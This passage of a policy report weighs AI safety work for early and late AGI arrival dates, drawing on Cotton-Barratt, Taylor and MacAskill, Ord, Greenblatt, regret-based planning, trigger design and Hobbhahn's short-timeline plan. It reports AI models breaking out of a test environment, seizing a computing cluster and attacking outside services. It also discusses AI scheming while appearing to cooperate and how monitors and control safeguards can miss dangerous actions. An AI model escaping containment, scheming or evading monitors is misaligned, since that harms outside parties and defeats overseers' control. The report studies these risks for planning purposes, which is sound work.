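Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned these considerations into a calculation that compares AI safety work for two cases. In the early case, roughly human-level AGI arrives within 20 years, by about 2035. In the later case, it arrives between about 2035 and 2085.

The calculation assumes that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is. Suppose it could take anywhere from 10 to 10,000 researcher-years, with each power of ten equally likely. Going from 10 researcher-years to 100 then raises the chance of success by about 33 percentage points. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 raises it by the same amount, but takes 9,000 more researcher-years instead of 90. Returns are therefore logarithmic, and the value of one more researcher-year is inversely proportional to the total done by the deadline.

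If AGI comes early, people will have had less time to work on safety, so the total will be smaller and each contribution will matter more. The comparison is:

**value of early-case work ÷ value of later-case work = (p₁ ÷ p₂) × (n₁ ÷ n₂) × (r₂ ÷ r₁)**

Subscript 1 is the early case and subscript 2 the later one. For each case, *p* is its probability, and *n* is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, which accounts for nearsightedness. The total work the problem will receive by its deadline is *r*. The last ratio has the later case on top because an extra unit of work is less valuable when the total is larger.

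Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, estimated the ratios. The last row of the table is for a second model.

| Ratio | Median | Range | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, early ÷ later | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 | 8 |
| Relevance of present work, early ÷ later | 1.5 | 0.5–3 | 5 |
| Total work by the deadline, later ÷ early | 10 | 1.4–30 | 5 |
| Work done so far, later ÷ early | 3 | 1–10 | 5 |

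Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. Extra work on the early case was worth about three times as much as extra work on the later one, although the early case was less than a quarter as likely.

### When work attracts more work

The first model assumes that extra work today does not affect how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt thought this was wrong, since research attracts students, funders and attention. The second model instead assumes that all work on a problem grows exponentially from the work already done. If someone raises the total by 1% today, it will still be 1% higher at the deadline, whenever that is.

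For example, suppose researchers have done 10 researcher-years of work on the early case and 30 on the later one, and both totals double every five years. If the early deadline is 20 years away and the later one 40, the totals will reach 160 and 7,680. One extra researcher-year now would grow to 16 by the early deadline and 256 by the later one, adding 10% to the early total but only 3.3% to the later one. With logarithmic returns, the benefit depends on the percentage increase, so the extra year does about three times as much good in the early case as in the later one.

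The dates no longer affect the result, which depends only on how likely each case is and how much work people have already done on it. With the median estimates, work on the early case is worth 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 times as much as work on the later case, so work on the later case is worth about one and a half times as much.

The models give different results because they include different effects of the large amount of future work on the later case. In the first model, that work makes each contribution less important. In the second, today's contribution helps bring about the future work and grows along with it. Most real work is somewhere between the two. Fixing a security flaw in one company's servers is closer to the first model because it recruits nobody, while teaching a course is closer to the second because its main effect may be to recruit people.

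Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the models, and concluded that work on neither case did several orders of magnitude more good than work on the other. The results weakly favoured doing more for the early case, and suggested that people working on the later case should put much of their effort into attracting others.

### How far the estimates can move the answer

The estimates vary so much that they could support almost any conclusion. In the first model, early-case work is 0.12 times as valuable using the lowest estimate of every ratio and 153 times as valuable using the highest. In the second model, the range is 0.17 to 17. Perhaps nobody held all the lowest or all the highest estimates, but Cotton-Barratt noted that replacing one person's estimates with another's could reverse the conclusion.

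The comparison also depends on the assumption of logarithmic returns. If the value of extra work fell only with the square root of total work, a tenfold difference in the total would change that value by a factor of about 3.2 instead of 10. The first model's result would then be 1.04, making the two cases about equally good.

Because of this uncertainty, Cotton-Barratt also asked which case people would neglect if they followed their instincts. People like problems that are close and concrete, which favours the early case. But they hate looking foolish, and someone who spends 20 years preparing for an unlikely early date will probably appear to have wasted them. He guessed that this fear was stronger, so the early case would get too little work. His guess was more plausible in 2015 than it is now, when several company leaders publicly predict early AGI.

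### What it is worth to prevent a takeover

Both models count only the chance of averting a catastrophe. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill argue that planners should also ask how good the future would be if catastrophe were averted. They compare worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Full automation of AI research could come before AGI as defined here.

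They distinguish two kinds of impact:

**takeover impact = reduction in the chance of AI takeover × value of the future without a takeover**

**trajectory impact = improvement in the value of that future × chance of avoiding a takeover**

Work on controlling AI has takeover impact because it makes an AI takeover less likely. Preventing a group of people from using AI to seize power has trajectory impact, because such a group could make the future go badly even if humans kept control of AI.

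To estimate the value of a future without a takeover, Taylor and MacAskill each guessed the chance of passing each of four tests, then multiplied the four chances. On the resulting scale, 0 is a future after AI takeover and 1 is the best achievable future. Each cell in the table gives Taylor's figure and then MacAskill's.

| Chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding rule by fewer than 20 people | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
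| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding serious failures of moral reflection or compromise | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Resulting value | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Averting takeover is therefore worth 29% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case by Taylor's estimates, and 54% more by MacAskill's. Reducing the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

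Taylor's first row shows why the middle date comes out best. In the 2027 case, Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over other countries, and a 22% chance that a few people would then seize power there. For China, the corresponding chances are 10% and 50%. The total risk of such a seizure is about 24%, most of it from the United States. In the 2035 case, the US contribution falls to about 6% because institutions have had time to prepare, while China's rises to 15%. China's contribution reaches 25% in the 2045 case.

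Taylor and MacAskill call several of these numbers illegible guesses, and say that making the estimates on a different day could have put the 2027 case first. They had expected later dates to look better until they considered China's growing influence. Their figures for the value of the future also differ about fivefold in the 2027 case, mainly because MacAskill thinks good enough values are much less likely to prevail than Taylor does. Taylor's 2045 figure of 0.14 may also be an arithmetic slip, since the four percentages behind it multiply to 0.16.

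Even if the numbers are right, the correction is small compared with the uncertainty in the earlier models. Dividing Cotton-Barratt's result of 3.3 by 1.29 or 1.54 gives 2.6 or 2.1, although the figures cover different periods. The correction also depends on a particular view of what makes the distant future valuable, so a government that wants to protect people alive today could reasonably leave it out.

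### Different advice for researchers and funders

Taylor and MacAskill think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately could plausibly reduce takeover risk at least 1.5 times as much in the 2027 case. They advise these people to focus on short timelines. People who already understand the problem would be the scarcest resource with so little time.

Taylor and MacAskill advise funders, by contrast, to focus on dates nearer 2035. A donor would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well by the end of 2027, because new organisations need time to hire and train staff. By 2035 there would be more projects to fund. Slower progress after research is automated might also give donors longer to pay for AI researchers that people could still control. Copying an AI worker is much easier than finding another human expert, so the same money could fund much more work.

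Resources might also grow in the meantime. In *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, the Effective Altruism Forum version of their note, Taylor and MacAskill (2026) cite past growth of 10 to 20% a year in the number of effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Money pledged to the movement grew by about 24% a year, excluding funds from the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. If resources grew by 10 to 25% a year, they would be two to six times as large after eight more years. But governments and other donors would probably spend more too, leaving fewer neglected opportunities.

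For work on trajectory impact, Taylor and MacAskill tentatively recommend aiming at later arrival dates, such as 2045. They expect a better chance of avoiding takeover if AGI arrives later, which makes improvements to the future more likely to count. If the chance were 60% in an early case and 80% in a late one, the same improvement would be worth a third more in the late case. They do not know whether improvements would also be easier to make. People would understand the problem better by 2045, but today's safety researchers have unusually close links to the leading companies and could lose influence if a government or a Chinese company took the lead.

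This advice leaves out the probabilities of the three dates, which Taylor and MacAskill deliberately set aside. A researcher who thinks 2035 is three times as likely as 2027 would need to reduce risk by 3.9 to 4.6 times as much in the 2027 case as in the 2035 case. Few people could be confident of doing that, and it is much harder than the 1.3 to 1.5 times needed if the two dates were equally likely.

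### Ord's case for slow projects

In January 2026, Ord replied to a forum post called *Propose a debate topic* by suggesting that effective altruists debate whether they were giving too little weight to longer timelines. His essay for Forethought developed the argument. If a book takes five years to have an effect and transformative AI has a one-in-five chance of arriving first, the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. It is still a better choice than an immediate project unless that project would do at least 80% as much good as the book would without that risk.

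Ord's own career includes two examples of slow projects that succeeded. In 2009, he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income. It now has more than 10,000 members, whose combined donations far exceed anything Ord could have given alone. Ord hesitated to write *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, because AGI might have come too soon. He now regards it as one of the best things he has done, because many people working on the largest risks have told him that it inspired them. Ord chose these successes with hindsight, so they show that slow projects can do enormous good but not how often they do.

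He guesses that people whose best option would take five to ten years should still choose it about half the time after accounting for when AGI might arrive. The best option is often several times better than the next, so it can remain the best even after a large discount. Under the invented distribution, a five-year project begun at the end of 2026 must be about 1.5 times as good as an immediate one, and a ten-year project about 2.2 times as good.

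The discount on slower projects should be larger if work does more good when AGI arrives early. Suppose finished work does five times as much good in the earliest fifth of cases, because few other people will have had time to contribute. An immediate project then does 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 units of good on average, while a five-year project that misses the early cases does 0.8. The slower project must be 2.25 times as good to match the immediate one, compared with 1.25 times if work did equal good in every case. Ord accepts that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and that this sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing too late.

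He wants governments, academics and civil society to prepare more for an early date. But he thinks people who already work on making AI go well may have gone beyond hedging against early arrival and be betting on it. He is not sure, because nobody has a full picture of what they are all doing.

### The argument for most people to focus on early dates

In a reply to the essay, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, agreed that the range of plausible dates is wide but argued that most people in the field should still focus on short timelines. At the time, he put the chance of full automation of AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five.

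These probabilities alone do not defeat Ord's argument. If AGI arrives too early for a five-year project in half of all cases, the project must be twice as good as an immediate one to be equally worthwhile, and Ord thinks good options often are. Greenblatt's conclusion therefore also depends on leverage. Greenblatt argues in the reply that early dates are neglected, that people can design better measures for a world much like today's, and that they think more practically about events that seem close. Greenblatt adds that early arrival is more dangerous, and that most measures do more good where the danger is greater. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt made a similar point, that safety researchers had focused too much on overly optimistic scenarios.

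Effort to avoid disaster does the most good when the outcome is in real doubt, so more danger does not always make the effort more useful. Suppose a measure multiplies the odds of avoiding disaster by 1.2. It would raise a 50% chance of avoiding disaster by 4.5 percentage points, a 90% chance by 1.5 points, and a 5% chance by 0.9 points. In *What timelines to act on* (2026), Delaney uses similar reasoning to argue that people who think disaster is fairly unlikely should concentrate on unusually early dates, because they should expect much of the remaining risk to come from them. Those who think disaster is very likely may, on the same reasoning, do more good by preparing for a late AGI, where success is at least possible.

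Greenblatt also expects work aimed at early AGI to be more useful if AGI comes late than work aimed at late AGI would be if it comes early. This seems right for a method of monitoring AI agents if researchers can keep improving the method. It seems less true of public warnings, because people who hear confident predictions of early AGI may stop listening when it does not come. A company can also use early dates as an excuse to go faster, by arguing that AGI is so close that a safety-minded developer must build it first.

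The objection Greenblatt takes most seriously concerns trajectory impact, which means improving the future beyond preventing takeover. If a large share of effort should go to this work, and the work has more leverage later, then many people should plan for later dates. Greenblatt doubts both premises but is very uncertain about them.

### The order of work

The choice is easier for people who can change what they work on. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in five years or in ten, and 100 researchers want to spend the same total effort preparing for each case. If five years pass without AGI, all of them will spend the next five preparing for the later case. They should therefore all spend the first five on the early case, even though it is no more likely.

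Delaney gives this as a reason to favour shorter timelines, but makes an exception for work that people can't rush at the end, such as building a community. The reasoning also fails for anyone who can't easily change plans. A researcher can change topics within months, but a student who gives up a medical degree to work on AI for two years may not get the place back.

Delaney leans towards acting as though AGI will arrive at around the 30th percentile date, which is late 2031 in the invented distribution, three years before the median. This is a rough guide for choosing projects, whereas the cost-ratio rule sets a deadline for a particular preparation. Delaney also thinks people should specialise. Employees of AI companies and senior officials can act immediately, so they should concentrate on very early dates, while school pupils should plan for later ones, even if both groups expect AGI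 at the same time.

### What a larger field changes

Far more people work on AI safety now than when Cotton-Barratt made the first estimates. The field had about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. If returns are logarithmic, this growth makes each extra researcher less valuable, whenever AGI arrives. One more researcher-year adds 1% to a total of 100 researcher-years, but only 0.02% to a total of 5,000.

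The comparison between dates depends more on how fast the field will grow from here. Growth from 400 to 1,100 in three years is about 40% a year. If it continues, people will have done about 7.5 times as much safety work by the end of 2034 as by the end of 2028. The end of 2034 stands for the later case here because, under the invented distribution, an AGI that arrives between 2029 and 2055 is as likely to come before that date as after it. Using this ratio in Cotton-Barratt's first model, with his estimate of 1.5 for relevance, gives:

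**(10% ÷ 80%) × 1.5 × 7.5 = 1.4**

Work for arrival by the end of 2028 is then worth 1.4 times as much as work for a later date. If growth slows to 20% a year after 2026, the total will be only 3.8 times as large, and the ratio falls to 0.7. The calculation counts all past and future work as equally useful for both cases, so it is only a rough guide. But it shows that having more workers later favors early work only if there are enough of them to outweigh the lower probability of an early date.

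The second model is less favourable to early-case work. In 2015, the median estimate was that people had done three times as much work on the later case as on the early one. If the field now concentrates on early dates, as Ord suspects, that ratio may be 1 or less. Under the model, early-case work would then be worth at most an eighth as much as later-case work, again using probabilities of 10% and 80%. This applies only to work whose main effect is to attract more work, such as founding a research field.

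The probability of early arrival can still settle the question. If a planner accepts a 50% chance of AGI before 2028, the middle of the range given by Lifland and colleagues, early arrival is at least as likely as all later dates combined. Work aimed at early arrival would then look much better than work aimed at later dates under the first model, and about equal to it even under the second. A planner who gives early arrival only a 10% chance needs a more specific reason to work on it, such as having skills that are useful now or knowing of an urgent task that nobody else is doing. Such tasks are probably easier to find in governments than in AI safety research, since most governments have done much less to prepare for an early date.

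## Plans that hold up whether AGI comes early or late

Informed forecasters disagree about whether the chance of AGI before 2028 is closer to 10% or 50%. A government that has to set a budget now, before they agree, can look for a plan that would turn out acceptably whichever forecaster is right.

*Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* uses the term "deep uncertainty" for situations like this, in which the people involved do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, which outcomes matter most or how probable different conditions are. Much of the research on deep uncertainty concerns climate and water policy, where structures such as dikes have to last through decades of conditions that nobody can forecast.

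### Choosing by regret

A plan's regret is the gap between its result and the best result any available plan could have achieved in the same circumstances. The table shows the regret for three plans, using invented losses in billions of dollars. Each loss includes the cost of preparing and the harm from AGI.

| Plan | Loss if AGI comes early | Loss if AGI comes late | Regret if early | Regret if late | Largest regret |
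|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare only for early arrival | 20 | 30 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Prepare only for late arrival | 100 | 5 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Prepare in stages | 35 | 12 | 15 | 7 | 15 |

A planner who prepares only for late arrival loses 100 if AGI comes early. Preparing for early arrival would have limited the loss to 20, so the regret is 80. Preparing in stages means doing the cheap or slow parts now and leaving the expensive parts until there is more evidence. Staging is at most 15 worse than the best plan, whenever AGI arrives, though it is never the best plan itself. The minimax regret rule picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which here is staging.

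A more cautious rule is to choose the plan with the smallest worst-case loss. That favours preparing only for early arrival, which loses at most 30, while staging could lose 35. But if AGI came late, preparing only for early arrival would lose 18 more than staging. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of economic models of climate change, warns that the worst-loss rule is often too conservative.

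Neither rule uses probabilities. If early arrival has probability *p*, the expected losses are:

**early only: 20p + 30(1 − p) = 30 − 10p**

**late only: 100p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 95p**

**in stages: 35p + 12(1 − p) = 12 + 23p**

Staging has the lowest expected loss when *p* is between about 10% and 55%. Below that range it is better to prepare only for late arrival, and above it only for early arrival. Someone who puts early arrival at 15% and someone who puts it at 50% can therefore support the same plan. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave chances of 35 to 65% for AGI before 2028, some below the 55% limit and some above it.

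Planners can also use probabilities for the questions on which people agree and regret for the rest. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) does this for climate policy. It averages over uncertain numbers within each model, but uses regret for the choice between models because experts disagree about how likely each one is to be right. Someone planning for AGI could likewise average over forecasts of chip production and use regret for the dispute about how much compute AGI needs.

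### What would change the choice

The staged plan loses only 35 in the early case because the table assumes planners can finish the later stages quickly. If they got less warning and lost 50, the largest regret from staging would be 30, and preparing only for early arrival would be the minimax choice. Staging would still have the lowest expected loss if the chance of early arrival were between about 12% and 38%. Planners would then have to decide how far to trust the probabilities.

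If the chance of early arrival is 25%, staging remains the best plan until its loss in the late case roughly doubles, from 12 to 25.

An odder weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option can change the ranking of the others. Suppose someone proposes a crash programme that would lose only 5 if AGI came early but 90 if it came late. It would minimise expected loss only if early arrival were more than 80% likely. But it lowers the best possible loss in the early case from 20 to 5, which raises the largest regret from staging to 30. Preparing only for early arrival still has a largest regret of 25, so it now ranks above staging, although neither plan has changed. Before calculating regret, planners should therefore remove options that nobody would seriously consider.

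### Looking for the futures in which a plan fails

Planners have to consider more than two futures. AGI might come late but without warning, or a government might halt development halfway. Robust decision making, a method that Robert Lempert and others developed at RAND, uses computer models to test a plan against hundreds or thousands of futures, without having to predict which one will happen. Analysts look for conditions common to the futures in which the plan fails, change the plan to cope with those conditions and test it again.

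An early study used the method to compare carbon taxes with subsidies for clean technology. The researchers simulated 1,611 futures that differed in 30 uncertain inputs, such as the cost of solar power. Taxes alone worked best if climate damage was small and new technology spread easily. Otherwise, combining taxes with subsidies worked better, and the combination had only a small regret where taxes alone did better. People who disagreed about the climate could see what they would have to believe to prefer taxes alone.

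Nobody has a comparable, well-tested model of how AGI would change a country, so planners would have to test most AGI plans by argument, which is still useful. For example, a government's plan to begin inspections when a company announces the public release of AGI fails if the company first uses the system internally for a year, and a better forecast of the release date would not fix it.

Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, argue that national security leaders have often neglected the hardest cases. American officials could foresee many of the trends behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms they might take. Chorev and Predd want leaders to be ready to change their strategies this decade, whether or not those leaders expect much from AI. Sarma and colleagues add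 that tools made for a difficult future often work well in an easier one.

All three of Chorev and Predd's examples are crises that happened. A fair test would also count the threats that governments spent heavily to prepare for but that never came. Assuming the worst is a good way to choose which futures to test, but as a rule for spending it would amount to the worst-loss rule and would tend to overspend in the same way.

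### Keeping later choices open

A staged plan needs a way to decide when the next stage should begin. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, developed one and tried it on Dutch water management. They estimate each measure's "sell-by date", when it will stop meeting its target. They then draw the possible switches between measures like lines on a metro map, so planners can see which first steps leave the most options open.

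Their example is the IJsselmeer, a lake that supplies large parts of the Netherlands with fresh water in dry periods. They estimated that current management would be good enough for about 30 years, and that modest improvements would add about ten. Later the government might have to raise the lake's water level, which would require new infrastructure, or get farmers to grow crops that tolerate salt and drought. It would not need to raise the level substantially before about 2080, but careless building before then could make this much harder. Planning rules that keep the option open are therefore a sensible early step. Newer model results suggested that current management might last about 50 years instead of 30, but the planning rules make sense on either estimate.

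Preparations for AGI also have sell-by dates, although these depend more on what AI can do than on the year. For example, a company can have engineers review all AI-written code until AI writes more than they can read. The company has to start developing another method before then. Haasnoot and colleagues also allow for this kind of lead time.

Dutch planners have decades to notice a change, whereas AI companies may have months. Even in the Netherlands, Haasnoot and colleagues explain, sea level and land use change gradually enough to track, but a trend in extreme river flows is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Growth in AI chips is more like sea level rise, which planners can follow as it happens. A better training method could be much harder to detect in advance, so a plan that relies on seeing it coming may fail.

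### Which policies depend on the date

Sarma and colleagues separate policies that are useful whenever AGI comes from those that make sense only for some dates. Governments would benefit at any date from technical experts, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track trends and forums for international coordination, even if AGI came from a technology unlike today's. A government that imposes strict safety requirements in the near term is assuming that AGI will come early, and one that takes a wait-and-see approach to jobs is assuming that it will come late. Governments should state these assumptions and revisit them as evidence comes in.

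Different policies also need different evidence. Security policy should respond to demonstrated capabilities, so officials need access to models before release. Once the system for helping workers exists, labour policy can respond to measured changes in jobs, wages and productivity. Sarma and colleagues would keep support for research, training and computing steady regardless of forecasts, because stopping and restarting these programmes wastes money and time.

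The advice on labour works only if disruption takes years. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that retraining might fail if AI automated a large share of office work at once, because there would be no comparable jobs to retrain for. The advice on research and computing includes subsidising AI development, which could bring AGI sooner, so people who think early arrival is especially dangerous would not consider the subsidies useful in every future.

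GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus drafted most of this RAND report, and human researchers directed, fact-checked and revised it. The AI drafting is a reason to check the report's facts against the original sources. It matters less for how the report sorts policies, because readers can judge that reasoning themselves.

### Five tests for low-regret measures

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, examined the request for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They found good evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research, but less evidence about how much it would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. They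 therefore looked for low-regret measures, which should:

- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its dangers prove unlikely;
- avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries;
- avoid creating a regulatory system that people are likely to misuse.

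In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose measures they think are worth taking whether AGI comes early or late. One of the clearest examples is an early-warning system for pathogens, which would cost $80 million a year and add genetic sequencing to the existing monitoring of travellers, wastewater and clinics. It would detect natural outbreaks as well as those caused with AI's help, and it would not restrict AI developers, so even someone who expects AGI after 2060 could support it.

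Technology for verifying international agreements is more of a gamble. The United States and China are unlikely to limit dangerous AI research unless each can check that the other is complying, preferably without seeing its secrets. An inspector might rerun a small sample of a data centre's computations, or use power meters to infer what kind of work its chips are doing. These methods are immature, and by some counts barely 50 people in the world work on them. Fist and colleagues propose a consortium, prizes and test equipment, including a prototyping cluster that might cost tens of millions of dollars.

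If the two countries never want an agreement, much of that money will have achieved little. But the sum is small, and without the research an agreement might be impossible when both sides want one. The United States set a precedent with Project Vela, which researched how to verify Soviet compliance with the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests. Like the Dutch planning rules, verification research holds up whether AGI comes early or late because it keeps an important option open at low cost.

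Tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment are harder to defend as low-regret. Fist and colleagues estimate that American companies have about ten times as much AI compute as Chinese companies and lead them by about eight months. They think tighter controls could raise the compute advantage to well over 100 times. Together with measures against theft and the copying of American models, this might extend the lead to more than two years, giving the United States more time to deal with dangers.

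However, these controls would limit hospitals and ordinary businesses in China as well as dangerous research, and would slow the spread of AI there. They would also disadvantage Chinese developers even if those developers were the more cautious ones. Fist and colleagues respond in part that chips are scarce, so each one sold to China is one fewer for American companies and defenders. They also admit that even a two-year lead would be fragile, because someone could steal the leading model's weights. Export controls may still be good policy, but the case for them depends on disputed judgements about China as well as on when AGI arrives.

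### What makes a trigger usable

In the terms Haasnoot and colleagues use, a signpost is information that planners track, and a trigger is the value at which they take a prepared action. The trigger has to come early enough for the action to work in time. If the signpost doubles at a steady rate:

**trigger value = dangerous value ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)**

Suppose a safeguard takes a year to build and must be ready before AI can complete software projects that take a person a month, or 20 working days. If the length of the projects AI can complete doubles every four months, it will double three times during that year, so work must start when AI can complete projects that take a person two and a half days. If it doubles every seven months, the figure Fist and colleagues cite for software engineering, work must start when AI can complete projects of about six days.

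One trigger Sarma and colleagues suggest is AI completing software projects that take several weeks without help. In this example, that trigger would come too late for a safeguard that takes a year to build, but it could still prompt planners to reconsider a forecast that AGI will arrive late.

An early trigger causes more false alarms. *Graphical Instruments for a timely adaptation to Climate Change* presents a way to plot possible trigger values against how confident planners could be that the policy needs to change. Its case study, on Dutch coastal flood protection, shows that planners can test a monitoring system before relying on it and redesign it if it would warn them too late. They can also accept more false alarms when the response takes little effort. For example, a low trigger value might start a week-long review, while a higher one starts construction.

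Vague wording can make a trigger useless. Haasnoot and colleagues observe that policymakers sometimes keep their targets vague, which makes it hard to tell whether a measure is working. The trigger based on software projects has this problem because whether it has been reached depends on the kind of project. Redwood Research estimates a 20-fold difference, so a model that manages eight-hour tasks on METR's set might manage 160-hour tasks, or four working weeks, when the results are easy to check. The trigger would then have been reached on the easily checked tasks but still be far off on METR's set.

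Sarma and colleagues also suggest a trigger that would apply once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. The closest figure is Anthropic's estimate of 26% for August, but it counts work that Claude led under human supervision, which is not the same as automated work. A company might also prefer to report a low number if a high one would bring new rules. A usable trigger should therefore specify the test, who runs it and who receives the result.

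Outsiders may never learn that AI has crossed a threshold inside a company. In July, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fist and colleagues point out that neither California's nor New York's AI law would have required OpenAI to disclose this.

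### Whether a response should be automatic

Sarma and colleagues want triggers to start a reassessment, but are wary of "trip wires" that start a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams, reached top scores on tests designed to stay difficult for years and gained users very quickly, but none of these milestones changed policy dramatically. Sarma and colleagues think this is partly because people find it hard to choose thresholds in advance, disagree about what crossing them means, and cannot foresee what response will be needed. For example, METR thought Anthropic's July models might have crossed a warning threshold, even though it considered the catastrophic risks low.

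The record of ignored milestones is weaker evidence against automatic responses than it seems. Governments had generally not prepared a response to AI passing a law exam, so the milestone had none to trigger. They can also act without a formal trigger. The American government restricted deployment after Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable, according to Fist and colleagues, who think more secure software might have made the restrictions unnecessary.

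A reasonable compromise is to make small, reversible responses automatic and leave large ones to judgement. If a model crosses a threshold, its developer could have to tell the government within days and restrict access to the model while officials decide what to do next. Some companies have made broadly similar commitments. Fist and colleagues leave the larger decision open. They propose that crossing a threshold should lead officials to consider moving researchers and chips from the riskiest automated research to safety work, better defences or wider use of existing AI.

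One of their example thresholds is an AI finding an efficient way to break a widely used encryption system such as RSA or AES. The theoretical attack Anthropic disclosed in November would not meet it, because the attack concerned newer standards and fell far short of breaking them. If the threshold had been "a serious weakness in a major encryption standard", officials might now be arguing about whether AI had crossed it.

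### Updating the indicators

Sarma and colleagues listed five kinds of evidence for governments to track and described the state of each in early 2026. Several of their descriptions are now out of date.

| Indicator | Early 2026 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about new problems | Well below experts on FrontierMath and another difficult test | 94% on FrontierMath by September |
| Automation of AI research | AI boosts productivity, but people direct the research | Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast, by METR's estimate; people still direct the research |
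| Economic effects | Gains for some workers, but none visible in national statistics | OpenAI and Anthropic reached $100 billion in combined yearly revenue by July; still no large effect on jobs or output |
| Spending on compute | $100 million to $1 billion for a leading training run | Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter |
| Dangerous capabilities | Broad knowledge, but limited ability to carry out complex operations alone | OpenAI's models attacked outside companies in July |

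The two spending figures measure different things, since Anthropic's covers much more than one training run. The changes in mathematics and hacking are much clearer. Under the approach Sarma and colleagues recommend, governments now have enough evidence to strengthen security, but not yet enough to begin large-scale support for displaced workers.

Evidence about automated research has changed especially quickly. In August, the Institute for Progress could still contrast Anthropic's signs of faster progress with Epoch AI's independent data, which showed no recent acceleration. METR's estimate from inside Anthropic came out two months later. This supports Sarma and colleagues' warning that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. They suggest that companies start using a standard format to record how much of their research AI does, so that they can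 share the figures securely with regulators if governments later need to coordinate.

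## What preparation for the earliest case contains and how much exists

At the start of 2025, few people had published a detailed plan for AGI arriving within two or three years. That January, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), mainly to prompt others to write better ones. He imagines a company that expects to build AGI by 2027 and will follow any safety plan that delays it by no more than three months.

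### Hobbhahn's minimum plan

Hobbhahn expected AI to be able to replace a top researcher at an AI company in 2027, a milestone closer to automated AI research than to AGI as defined here. He argued that anyone who gave this more than about a 10% chance should have a plan for it. His other assumptions are deliberately pessimistic: alignment research produces no breakthroughs, governments pass no major laws or treaties, and no company is willing to stop racing.

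Under those conditions, Hobbhahn thought two things had to go right. First, the company must protect its model weights and training secrets, because a thief could run a stolen model without safeguards. He asked for at least level 4 on RAND's five-level security scale, which should stop most routine operations by the world's leading hacking agencies. Second, the first AI that greatly speeds up research must not get away with scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals while appearing to cooperate. The company could then have that AI do a century's worth of safety research in less than a year and use the results to make the next model safe.

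The plan therefore leaves most of the alignment problem to AI. People only have to reach the point where they can safely hand it over. The table lists what Hobbhahn wanted companies to do before then.

| Measure | What it involves | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Readable reasoning | Keep models whose written reasoning shows why they act, even if they cost twice as much to run, or five times as much for high-stakes work | Essential |
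| Monitoring | Give a full team the job of building automatic monitors, starting with AI agents that work inside the company | Essential |
| Control | Develop safeguards that work even if the model is trying to defeat them | Essential |
| Study of scheming | Examine, for example, 100 million real responses, and decide in advance how to react to what turns up | Essential |
| Evaluations | Test models' abilities and behaviour, and whether monitoring and control work | Essential |
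| Security | Protect weights and secrets, and give security staff new models about three months before release | Essential |
| Current alignment training | Check that it does not give models long-term goals or make them resist correction | Important |
| Fundamental research | Continue it, without relying on it | Important |
| Openness | Explain safety plans to staff, outside experts and the public | Important |
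| Safety culture | Have leaders agree on what evidence would make them pause | Important |

If a model's written reasoning is readable and honest, monitoring is the main defence and control is the backup; otherwise, their roles are reversed.

Hobbhahn admits that nobody has shown these safeguards fail in different ways. If monitoring and control each miss 10% of dangerous actions, 1% get past both when the misses are unrelated, but 10% do when both miss the same ones. He also admits an inconsistency, since a company that refuses to wait more than three months might also refuse to pay more for readable reasoning. He compares the plan to adding brakes to a car that still has no airbags or seatbelts.

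A reader replied that the plan assumes governments will not react in time. The reader outlined an alternative in which researchers demonstrate dangerous abilities to senior officials, governments prepare for emergencies, and the trailing companies decide in advance what to do if one company pulls far ahead. The objection looks stronger now, because the American government restricted deployment after Anthropic released Claude Fable.

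### Google DeepMind's approach

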